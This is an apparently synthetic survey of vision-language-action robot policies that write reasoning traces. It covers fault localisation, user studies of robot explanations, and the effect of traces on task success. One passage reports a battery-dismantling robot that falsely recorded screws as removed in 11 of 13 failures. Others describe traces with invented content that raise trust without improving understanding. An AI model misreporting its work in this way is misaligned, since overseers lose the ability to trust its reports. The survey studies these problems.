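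The survey describes a more concrete case, in which a robot using a coding system called ASPIRE could not reach its destination. ASPIRE's record showed that a single call had failed because the target was within about 20 centimetres of a table edge, which triggered collision avoidance. The system replaced the call with a routine that tries several angles of approach. According to the survey, ASPIRE's large overall gains came from its record-keeping and skill library together, so they cannot be credited to the record-keeping alone.

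### Models that instruct other models

Many newer robots combine a large model that decides what to do with a faster process that moves the arm. *π0.5 (2025)*, a policy for mobile robots, uses a single network for both. The network first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then uses it to predict the next group of movements.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025)* uses a reasoning model and a VLA. According to Li and colleagues, the reasoning model calls the VLA as a tool and sends it instructions in natural language. The VLA can then generate smaller steps, such as "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", before it outputs the movement. An engineer can compare the instruction with these steps to help locate an error. If the instruction is to sort the laundry and the VLA generates a step about moving towards a shoe, the error probably arose in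 the VLA, but if the instruction itself mentions the shoe, the error arose earlier.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also claims that displaying these steps lets its developers predict what the robot will do, and that this improves trust and safety. It describes the benefit qualitatively and does not measure trust. The passage is about developers inspecting the text, not people who work beside the robot.

As with other camera-equipped skills, the text does not necessarily determine the movement, and it can also be out of date. Zhang and Deng explain that a fast policy often predicts between half a second and two seconds of movement from one observation. The policy cannot react to anything new while the robot carries out that movement, so the text may still describe a successful approach after the object has rolled away.

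Some modular designs have no text at all between their parts. Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, divided a policy into a task module and a robot module so that a new robot could reuse what another had learned. In symbols, the action of robot r on task k comes from

f_r(g_k(task observation), robot observation)

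where g_k is the task module and f_r the robot module. The output of g_k is a vector whose meaning nobody specified, and training settled what its numbers stand for. Devin and colleagues kept the vector small so that modules from different pairs would fit together, not so that people could understand it.

Such a design can still help locate a fault. If one robot module fails with every task module, but those task modules work on other robots, the robot module is probably at fault. An engineer can find this out by swapping modules, without reading any messages. The interfaces in the table differ mainly in how much an engineer can learn before having to swap modules.

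| Interface | What a person can read | What stays hidden or is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The step the robot is attempting | Exact position, force and timing |
| Program | The order of steps, the conditions and any stated numbers | How the detectors and learned skills work, and any contact that no line measures |
| Image of the desired result | Where objects should end up | Force, timing and the reason for choosing that result |
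| Learned vector | Nothing directly | The meaning of the message, though it may carry the most detail |

### When every part passes its own test

A good breakdown of failures needs a test for each part. Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, provide one for a simulated robot that has to post a package. A language model plans the task and writes a check for each step, while conventional software searches for grasps and arm paths. The plan and the check were correct 100% of the time for all four steps. The success of the movements varied widely:

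| Step | Movement succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Open the mailbox | 43.5 |
| Put the package in | 28.5 |
| Raise the flag | 62.0 |
| Close the mailbox | 94.2 |

From this, an engineer can see that inserting packages needs work before the planner does. The perfect planning and checking scores would be harder to match on a real robot, because the planner and the checker both had access to the simulator's exact state.

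Ha and colleagues also describe a fault that no one could trace to a single part from these scores. Their system chooses a grasp without considering where the package has to go, so the robot can pick up the package securely but in a way that rules out every placement. In that case, the grasp succeeds and the placement software correctly finds no solution. Multiplying the four movement rates gives about 7%, but the system completed the whole task in only 3% of episodes, even with retries. Steps that interfere with one another would produce such a gap, though the trials may also have differed in other ways.

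Learned skills have the same problem. Li and colleagues report on a study in which one picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time on its own. When a language model chained skills together for ten household tasks, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the planned steps. Much of the trouble came from starting positions. Engineers had tested each skill from tidy ones, but in a chain it had to start from wherever the previous skill had left the arm and objects. Someone reading a log of "pick: success" and "place: failure" would blame the second skill, even if the first had left the object tilted in the gripper.

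### A mug that never reached the sink

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put a mug in the sink. The robot drives to the sink and opens its gripper, but the mug is still on the counter. The log below is invented, but its parts resemble those of the systems described above.

| Time (s) | Part | Recorded message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Planner | Pick up the mug, because it is dirty |
| 0.4 | Detector | Mug at x = 0.42 m, y = 0.10 m, confidence 0.91 |
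| 0.5 | Grasp skill | Started with this position |
| 3.6 | Gripper sensor | Fingers closed, gap 0 mm |
| 3.8 | Success checker | Mug picked up |
| 3.9 | Planner | Go to the sink |

The planner chose a sensible first step. The success checker was wrong, because the fingers had closed completely and even a thin handle would have left a gap between them. Given the checker's report, the planner's decision to drive to the sink was reasonable. An engineer could prevent the pointless trip by making the checker account for the finger gap. Real robots make similar mistakes too. Li and colleagues mention a robot for dismantling car batteries that failed 13 times on its harder task in one mode of operation. In 11 of those failures, it had falsely reported success, recording screws as removed when they were still in place.

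The log does not record why the fingers missed. The detector may have given the wrong position, the grasp skill may have gone to the wrong place, or the mug may have slid away when the fingers touched it. An engineer who measures the counter might find that the mug was at y = 0.12 metres, two centimetres from where the detector placed it. The engineer can then put the mug back and run the grasp skill ten times with each position. If it succeeds nine times with the measured position and twice with the detector's, the two-centimetre error explains most of the misses. Replacing the position is the same kind of intervention as replacing a reasoning trace, but the engineer knows exactly what information the replacement changes.

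The log might still not show which part to repair. The detector's specification could allow errors of up to two centimetres, while the team tested the grasp skill only with errors of up to one. Both parts would then pass their own tests. The engineers could improve the detector, train the grasp skill to tolerate larger errors, or have the robot look again from closer up, but they cannot determine from the log which is best.

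If the grasp also failed with the measured position, the engineer would have to look for the fault inside the skill, which is much slower. A learned skill typically outputs target positions, and separate motor controllers turn these into force. Zhang and Deng explain that the policy neither observes nor represents that conversion. A log of target positions would therefore look normal even if the hand had pushed the mug aside. A force sensor or a video could reveal the push, but the engineer still could not identify the calculation in the network that caused it.

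The planner's remark that the mug was dirty is also unexplained. The person had asked for the mug by name, so the planner might well have chosen the same step if the mug had been clean.

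## What people understand from robot explanations

The engineer who investigated the missing mug could check a log, measure the counter and repeat the grasp. Most people who deal with a robot have only what they see and what the robot tells them. Studies of such people measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. An explanation may help a person predict the robot's next action, name the cause of a failure or correct the failure. It may also increase their trust, meaning their willingness to rely on the robot, which is good only if the robot deserves it. Studies also measure satisfaction, meaning how much people like the explanation.

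### Opening a medicine bottle

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps (*A tale of two explanations*, 2019). It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. A symbolic planner stored the possible sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and a neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot combined the planner and the network to choose each action.

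The team then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing on the same bottle. Four groups also saw an explanation: the planner's steps in real time, the gripper forces in real time, both displays together, or a text summary at the end. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt with no explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

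| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1 |
| Gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1 |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4 |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3 |

The planner's steps raised both trust and prediction accuracy. The text summary raised prediction accuracy by 11 points but did not raise trust. The paper treats prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because it assumes people trust a machine more when they can predict it, but the text group's results contradict this. The higher trust in other groups is not clearly an improvement either. All five groups watched the same robot, so a trust rating of 82 is more accurate than one of 72 only if the robot is that reliable.

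Edmonds and colleagues also conclude that the parts of a robot that raise people's trust the most are not necessarily those that contribute most to its performance. The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times, and the combined system clearly performed better than either part alone. The force-based network did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock, yet displaying the forces did not significantly raise people's trust or improve their predictions. Across all the bottles, however, the two parts performed about equally well (p = 0.72), so the mismatch is clearest on the hardest bottle. The mismatch may also depend on the display, which showed force as a colour between green and red on a picture of the gripper, and people might have learned more from a better picture.

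### Naming the cause of a failure

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) asked people to diagnose failures by a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. Participants watched a video, chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Each person read only one style of explanation, and the team analysed 238 sets of responses. The table uses the example of a robot with a low battery.

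| What the explanation contained | Example | Correct diagnoses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | It was going from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| The failed action | It could not follow its path | No improvement | Little change |
| The failed action and earlier actions | It set off, slowed down and stopped | No improvement | Rose |
| The failed action and its circumstances | It could not reach its destination because it was low on power | Rose | Rose |
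| All of these except the goal | It set off, then stopped because it was low on power | Rose | Rose |

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and included the real cause in the last two styles, so it is unsurprising that those styles helped. More worryingly, the third style, which accurately described what the robot had done but not why, made people more confident in their diagnoses without improving them.

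DeepThinkVLA's reasoning traces mostly cover the scene and the next subgoal, and they may have a similar effect. Someone who reads them after the arm drops an object could feel better informed without knowing why it fell, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Explanations that people like

People can also like an explanation that makes their predictions worse. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 29 people predict the next move of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task, read an explanation, and predict again. A separate language model wrote the explanations. In the team's own method, a decision tree learned to imitate the agent, and the language model put the tree's rules for the current situation into ordinary sentences. In a simpler method, the language model received only examples of what the agent had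 observed and done.

With the tree-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were four times those with no explanation and fourteen times those with the simpler method. These ratios suggest that the simpler explanations were worse than none. Yet people who compared the tree-based and simpler explanations side by side showed no significant preference. They did prefer a human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although the expert's explanations did not lead to significantly better predictions.

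Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks had no detectable relationship to which explanations contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as equal or better, because it could have been true of a different agent. This is a serious problem for reasoning traces, which often contain invented objects. A person watching a video can check whether a car mentioned in the trace is there, but cannot check whether a plausible reason is the real one.

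### Helping people steer a robot arm

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied correction on a real arm that 25 people steered with a joystick. The robot guessed which object the person wanted and helped to reach it, using the command

u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

where u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's own command towards the object it has guessed, and α grows with its confidence. If the guess is wrong, the robot pulls against the person. Each participant worked without feedback, with a box on a screen around the guessed object, with boxes and confidence scores for every candidate, and with spoken versions of both displays.

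All four kinds of feedback kept the robot's guess on the right object more of the time and reduced how often it switched between objects, which the researchers used to count corrections. The full list of candidates worked no better than the single box. The guess is part of the calculation that moves the arm, so participants saw a real cause of the motion, which a VLA's trace may not be.

Trust, by contrast, rose significantly only in a cluttered recycling task and only with the single box, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In a simpler task of putting groceries on shelves, no type of feedback raised it significantly. Preferences also depended on the task, with 52% of participants liking the full on-screen list best for the shelves but only 16% for the recycling. Most participants were young people from a university campus. People with motor impairments, who might depend on such an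 arm, could have different needs.

Typed corrections also helped Zawalski and colleagues' policy and the programs written by ARCHITECT. But neither trial compared people who could read the robot's text with people correcting the same robot who could not.

### What trust ratings leave out

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2022) compared seven types of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about short texts while a virtual assistant, not a physical robot, suggested answers. The researchers wrote the explanations. People found probability scores less explanatory than similar past cases, sentences naming the most relevant detail, or counterfactuals, which described what would have to change for the assistant to suggest its second most likely answer instead.

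People who found the assistant more explainable also trusted it more and tended to score better. This is a correlation, and people who were doing well may have rated the explanations more favorably. Explanations did not change how often people followed the assistant's suggestions, so reported trust is a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on a machine.

People may not notice when their trust in a robot changes. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had participants supervise a robot while doing a second task, which let them measure trust without relying on a questionnaire. An explanation initially affected how much participants trusted the robot, but the effect faded over repeated trials. Participants' survey answers did not show these changes.

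In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject a language model's plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without, while their trust did not change significantly. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. The improvement therefore shows that people mostly use the answer when they are given it, and is little evidence of how a planner's own reasons would affect their judgment.

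### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who read a VLA's own reasoning trace can predict the robot's behavior better than people who see only the video. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes chain of thought as a well-known way to make these systems more interpretable and mentions traces that users can edit, but neither point shows that readers understand the robot. In earlier studies, people who checked driving traces judged whether the text was accurate, not whether it helped them predict what the car would do.

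An October 2026 experiment with a robotic guide dog comes closer. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes short explanations from information about obstacles and, in some conditions, the route. The researchers expected the extra information to make the explanations clearer and more trustworthy, and they measured perceived quality and trust. Those ratings matter for someone who has to walk with the robot, but a person could give high ratings and still fail to predict its next turn.

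### Indirect evidence from language models

Experiments with written reasoning from chatbots are more common, but they are only indirect evidence about robots because the readers judge answers to questions and don't watch a machine move.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models on different kinds of reasoning trace. Long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the best results in three of the four. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, with 25 people rating each kind. The R1 traces came last, scoring 3.46 out of 5 on whether readers could follow every step. Short traces that a program had generated from the relevant facts scored 4.84 but were among the worst for training.

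This supports distinguishing text that helps a model learn from text that people find easy to read. But participants rated the training material, not what the small models wrote afterwards, and did not have to predict anything. A long, tiring trace could still contain the detail someone needs to find an error.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 559 people solved ten logic problems with a language model's help. Participants saw the model's answer alone, its full reasoning before the answer, or a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. Summaries increased trust and made the experience more pleasant, but people performed no better than with the answer alone. Full reasoning from a wordy open-weight model made them perform worse. People substantially overestimated how well they had done in every condition.

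Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems, with 25 people in each condition, and made half of the model's answers wrong. Their accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates:

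| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| Reasoning trace | 76 | 55 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

These figures are more favorable to reasoning traces than the paper's conclusion is. The trace greatly increased acceptance of correct answers and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. It raised the overall accuracy of people's judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%, as did arguments for and against. But only the arguments for and against made people noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers, which would matter more than overall accuracy when a robot is about to do something dangerous. The groups were small, so differences of a few points could be chance.

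The tone of the text can also change people's decisions. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 68 people in which a sentence expressing confidence or doubt was added to a model's reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence and 84% with the doubtful one. They also accepted 86% of answers whose reasoning contained a planted error. In the paper's example of such an error, the answer was still right, so accepting such answers was not necessarily a mistake.

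*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the closest template for testing robot explanations. Hong and Roth showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

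### How to test understanding of a robot

A comparable test for a robot could work like this:

1. Record a robot's videos and reasoning traces, and stop each video just before a choice that the picture leaves open. If the gripper is already touching the apple, the trace has nothing to add.
2. Assign people at random to see the video alone, the video with the robot's trace, or the video with a commentary that another model wrote without access to the robot's policy. If the commentary works as well as the trace, then the trace adds little that an outside observer could not.
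3. Ask for the next action from a fixed list, and ask separately for confidence and trust. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) uses these three questions after clips of a mobile robot that last about ten seconds.
4. For failures, plant the fault, for example by moving an object after the detector has located it. The experimenters then know the cause that participants have to identify.
5. Ask whether the robot should continue, and pay people for correct decisions. This measures whether they rely on the robot when they should.
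6. Let participants type a correction, then run the robot with it and record whether it succeeds.

Studies need to report results separately for accurate and inaccurate traces. Suppose people predict 60% of a robot's actions correctly from video alone. When they also see the trace, they predict 90% correctly if it names the right action and 25% if it names the wrong one. If the trace is right in 80% of the videos, their average is 77%, a gain of 17 points. That average would hide a 35-point loss when the trace is wrong, which is when someone most needs to intervene.

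The question also has to specify a time window. DeepThinkVLA's fingers usually stayed still for the ten steps after its text mentioned grasping or releasing. Over that window, someone who took the text literally would predict the fingers' movement far less accurately than someone who always answered "no movement". Scores might be very different if the question asked which way the fingers would next move, whenever that happened.

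Good predictions would not show that a trace is faithful, because people would predict policies A and B equally well on ordinary roads. To show that they understood how the policies differ, participants would have to predict what each one does when an experimenter deletes a pedestrian from the text while the pedestrian is still on the road. The two policies would respond differently in that case.

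### When a new trace arrives every second

People in such a test could pause the video and read, but someone standing beside a working robot cannot. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, a fifty-word trace takes more than twelve seconds to read. A robot that wrote one such trace every second would produce 500 words during a ten-second clip, which would take about two minutes to read. By the time a person finished the first trace, the scene it described would have changed.

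Reading the text aloud would not solve this. In Belsare and colleagues' study, the detailed spoken feedback listed likely targets with their confidence scores. No one preferred it for the shelving task, and only 8% did for the recycling task. One participant called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". The brief version played only when the robot's guess changed, and some people liked being able to keep their eyes on the arm.

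A VLA could similarly display only its current subtask. That would be easy to read, but it might omit the information people need to spot an error. For the robot that confused a hammer with a screwdriver, the subtask "pick up the screwdriver" would look correct, while the labelled box would reveal the mistake. Researchers would therefore have to test the short display separately, with the robot moving, and measure how quickly people stop the robot before an error and how often they stop it unnecessarily. The full trace is better suited to a replay after a failure, when the reader has time to compare it with the video.

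## Task success with and without written reasoning

A policy that reasons in text has to generate the text before it can move, which delays the action. The main argument for accepting that delay is better performance. If a robot succeeds just as often without its reasoning trace, developers have a strong reason to switch the trace off. Comparing success rates with and without the trace also gives some indication of whether the text influences the action, because a policy that performs equally well without the text has another way to choose.

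### A gain of 28 points

In 2024 Zawalski and colleagues compared their reasoning policy with a version of OpenVLA trained on the same BridgeData V2 recordings but without reasoning traces. They also trained a version whose "naive" chain of thought contained only plans and subtasks, with no movements, gripper positions or object boxes. Each policy made 314 attempts on a real arm, about half of them filmed from an unfamiliar camera angle.

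| Policy | Success, familiar view (%) | Success, unfamiliar view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no text | 44 | 30 |
| Plans and subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| Full embodied trace | 66 | 64 |
| RT-2-X, no text | 47 | 48 |

The full trace added 22 percentage points to the success rate from the familiar view and 34 from the unfamiliar one, or 28 on average. Plans and subtasks alone added only 4 points from the familiar view, but 18 from the unfamiliar one. The policy with the full trace also beat RT-2-X, which has about eight times as many parameters and was trained on more robot data. But with the full trace, success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30% from the familiar view.

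Generating about 350 tokens instead of 7 slowed the policy, so Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time. In a comparison of 25 trials, this made the policy 24% faster, and it succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 63% when it regenerated the whole trace at every step. They used the faster method for their main results, so the policy that achieved the 28-point gain was often following a plan written several steps earlier.

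Unlike plain OpenVLA, the reasoning policy learned from the traces during training and wrote traces while performing tasks. Either difference could have produced the gain.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

In their study of training strategies, Chen and colleagues considered three reasons why traces might help. Traces could improve the network's representations, because a network that has to predict where the carrot is must encode the carrot's position in its internal vectors and can then use that information to choose an action. They could also make learning easier by breaking the difficult step from image to movement into smaller ones. Or they could just give the network more computation before it acts, since every extra token adds processing.

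They designed variants to test each explanation:

- **Pre-training.** The network first learns only to write traces, then learns only to act.
- **Co-training.** Half of each training batch teaches it to write traces and the other half teaches it to act, but the two never appear in the same example.
- **Reasoning dropout.** The trace precedes the action in some examples and is missing from others, so the policy learns to act either way.
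- **Scaffolding.** The trace is part of the input during training, with the same kind of dropout, but the network never has to predict it.
- **Thinking tokens.** Meaningless filler takes the place of the trace, in training and in use.

Pre-training, co-training and dropout test the idea of better representations, scaffolding tests easier learning, and filler tests extra computation.

The simulated trials used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks. Each policy attempted every task 50 times in the standard scenes, 50 times with the objects moved, and 50 times with added distractors as well. The nine policies made 121,500 attempts in total. Chen and colleagues then ran 444 trials on a real arm with four of the training methods, using tasks based on BridgeData V2.

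| Training | Text while acting | LIBERO-90 success (%) | Real-arm success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full traces | Full trace | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Pre-training | None | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3 | |
| Co-training | None | 69.3 | |
| Thinking tokens | 100 to 300 filler tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | |

On LIBERO-90, almost all the benefit of written reasoning came from training. The dropout policy wrote nothing while performing tasks, yet it scored within 0.2 points of the policy that wrote full traces, well within the margin of error. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in that the network never has to learn to write the traces, and it scored 6.1 points lower than dropout. Learning to write the traces therefore helped much more than just seeing them during training, which helped a little.

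Filler made the policy worse, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning traces help by adding computation. However, the LIBERO-90 policies were built on MiniVLA, which has only about one billion parameters, and a larger network might make better use of filler. The team also did not test filler on the real arm.

The weak result for co-training is harder to explain, because the network saw the same traces and actions as in pre-training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the co-trained network used largely separate parameters for writing traces and for acting. In pre-training, all the parameters had already adapted to writing traces before the network learned to act, so its actions had to build on those parameters. Chen and colleagues did not inspect the networks to confirm this explanation.

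### Where writing still helped

On the real arm, the policy that wrote full traces had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the dropout policy without text. Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from the variety of the data. The traces for any one LIBERO-90 task are nearly identical, so a network can learn them, whereas BridgeData V2 covers thousands of tasks. Without text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or ran into something. In one example, the dropout policy drove the arm into a raised platform and a pot. With text, the arm lifted high enough to clear both. When the target was high up, success was 58.3% with full traces, 25.0% for the dropout policy without text, and 8.3% for the policy trained on actions alone.

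The advantage of full traces over pre-training is less certain. Each policy had only about 111 real trials, and the 8-point lead is not much larger than its standard error of about 6 points. Results varied widely by task. With full traces, the arm reached for the named ketchup, wrench or mallet in 66.7% of attempts, while the pre-trained policy never did. But the pre-trained policy always succeeded at moving one vegetable to the left or right of another, compared with 75% for the policy that wrote full traces. A robot that learns from traces but acts without writing them may therefore lose little or no performance.

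Chen and colleagues also print examples of successful attempts in which the reasoning trace describes invented or incorrect features. Written reasoning can raise the average success rate even if some of its statements are unnecessary or false.

The headline speed comparison understates how much written reasoning slows the robot. The reasoning policy made about 1 to 1.2 decisions per second and the silent policies about 3.5, but the reasoning policy ran on a more powerful graphics card with optimised software. On the same consumer card without that optimisation, it made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for policies of the same design without text, which makes it six to thirteen times slower. At 0.4 decisions per second, the robot waits two and a half seconds for each new action.

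### Which parts of a trace help

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) breaks the reasoning trace into fields and tests them separately. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and several other institutions, assembled 978,743 recordings from five public datasets, about 2,593 hours of robot motion, with automatically generated traces. To test the fields, they trained a four-billion-parameter policy on VLABench tasks. The policy wrote the chosen fields and then generated its action as tokens.

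They did this in three settings. In one, the policy started from a vision-language model with no robot training. In another, it first trained on BridgeData V2 with the same kinds of text. The last added reasoning dropout, which removed the text from half the examples. The first row of the table gives the success rate without text, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Text in the trace | No robot pre-training | Bridge pre-training | Bridge pre-training with dropout |
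|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning about the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement in words | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current position of the gripper | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
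| Movement and reasoning | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The two fields that helped on their own, movement and path, are almost the action itself. A typical movement entry is "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", which software computes from what the arm did next in the recording. The path lists the points in the image that the gripper will pass through. Goals, plans and reasoning did not help on their own, although reasoning added about a point when combined with movement.

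Training a robot to perform better may not also produce good explanations. A person can use "move left 4 cm" to predict the arm's motion, but it does not give a reason for the movement. A developer who kept only the fields that raise the score would keep a description of the motion and might drop the reason for it.

The smaller differences in the table call for caution. VLABench has five tracks, which test conditions such as unfamiliar object categories and textures. Without pre-training, adding the goal lowered the score on every track by exactly 1.2 points, and adding the plan lowered it by exactly 0.8. The effects of the subtask and reasoning fields were equally uniform across tracks. Even with 500 trials per track, chance alone would normally shift each score by a point or two. The contrast between movement and goals is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence that adding goals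 lowers performance is weak.

Pre-training also reduced the value of the text. A policy with all the fields but no robot pre-training reached 27.2%, one with pre-training but no text reached 25.2%, and one with both, plus dropout, reached 29.2%. Policies can apparently get some of the text's benefit from more robot data instead.

### How text can make the action worse

Object boxes and gripper positions did little harm without pre-training, but each lowered task success by about six points with it. The researchers attribute this to label quality. The simulator provides exact positions for the VLABench labels, whereas the labels for real recordings come from imperfect automatic methods such as object detectors. A detector may draw a box in slightly different places in two nearly identical frames, so the network has to learn two different answers for almost the same scene. The researchers call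 this "CoT contamination". Dropout reduced the declines to about one point, presumably because half the training examples no longer contained the faulty labels.

Errors can also build up while the robot is working. During training, the correct trace always precedes the action, but in use the policy has to continue from its own trace, including any mistakes. If it writes the wrong position for the cup, it generates every later token, including those for the movement, from text that contains the mistake, and each wrong token can lead to more errors. Long traces leave more room for this. If, purely for illustration, each token had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a harmful error, about 30% of 350-token traces would contain at least one.

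Adding more pre-training data did not fix the problem. With pre-training on BridgeData V2 alone, the policy that wrote text and then action tokens improved by about a point or less on most tests. With three more datasets, it scored 1.6 to 2.4 points lower on the LIBERO suites than with no pre-training, and 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on VLABench, even with dropout. The results don't include a policy trained on the same extra recordings without text, so the recordings themselves could be partly responsible. But a policy with a different design kept improving as the same team added data, which suggests that the problem lies in how the first policy generates its actions.

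Yin and colleagues added reasoning traces to π0-FAST, a policy that generates its actions one token at a time. Its success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each decision took four times as long. Traces did help DeepThinkVLA, which generates all its action numbers in a single pass. After identical reinforcement learning, the version trained with traces reached 97.0%, compared with 93.8% for a version that never had any. The losses therefore appear when the policy also has to generate its actions token by token after the text, and writing before acting is not harmful in itself.

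### A policy that learns from text and acts without it

The Tsinghua and Xiaomi team used these results to design ERVLA, which learns to write traces but does not need to write any while controlling the robot. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate network generates smooth movements from the model's stored vectors. Half the training examples include the trace. During training, the vision-language model also proposes five candidate movements and estimates how wrong each is, which pushes its vectors to carry information useful for control. The movement network cannot read the parts of the input added for this exercise, because it could otherwise copy from them instead of using the scene.

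Without writing any text during the test, ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus trials and 53.2% of VLABench trials, compared with 85.5% and 48.1% for π0.5. Removing the traces from its training lowered its scores to 70.8% and 40.9%, so the traces helped even though the policy never wrote them during the test. Removing the candidate movements but keeping the traces lowered the scores even more, to 61.9% and 39.2%. Traces seem to help only when something else in training connects them to control.

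On a real robot, ERVLA succeeded in 55% of trials and π0.5 in 53%. ERVLA did better, at 42% to 31%, when the instruction described an object indirectly, as in "put away the object that is not a fruit". Each policy made only 25 attempts at such tasks, so the difference is about three attempts. A policy that wrote a full trace before each action succeeded in only 24% of all trials, which the team attributes to its slowness and to errors in the text. But that policy used an older design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing.

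ERVLA can still write a reasoning trace when asked, but its benchmark scores in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* come from the setting where it is not required to, so they do not show whether writing one would have raised or lowered them. Karnik and colleagues found that removing DeepThinkVLA's traces at run time did not detectably reduce its success.

### Reusing old text

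Developers who want to keep the trace can reduce the delay it causes. Duan and colleagues examined 1,110 recordings from BridgeData V2 and found that, on average, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next. Their method, Fast ECoT, therefore reuses the previous trace. It generates the action and all parts of the trace at the same time rather than in order, and each part uses the previous step's version of the parts before it as context. The asynchronous version sends out the action as soon as it is ready and updates the trace in the background. Neither version requires retraining.

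Duan and colleagues tested these methods on LIBERO and on a real Franka arm, using the same graphics card throughout.

| Method | LIBERO success (%) | Time per step (s) | Real-arm success (%) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trace at every step | 70.3 | 5.0 | 64.0 | 5.6 |
| High-level text renewed every five steps | 66.5 | 3.5 | 47.8 | 4.3 |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0 | 2.2 | 63.3 | 2.5 |
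| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5 | 0.7 | 70.0 | 0.7 |

The asynchronous version was more than seven times as fast as writing a new trace, and it succeeded at least as often. Duan and colleagues suggest that reusing text smooths out inconsistencies between one trace and the next. Zawalski and colleagues found no loss from renewing the high-level text every five steps, but in Duan and colleagues' tests on the Franka arm, doing so lowered success by 16 points. Zawalski and colleagues' comparison had only 25 trials, and the two studies used different robots and tasks, so the method may be less reliable than it first appeared.

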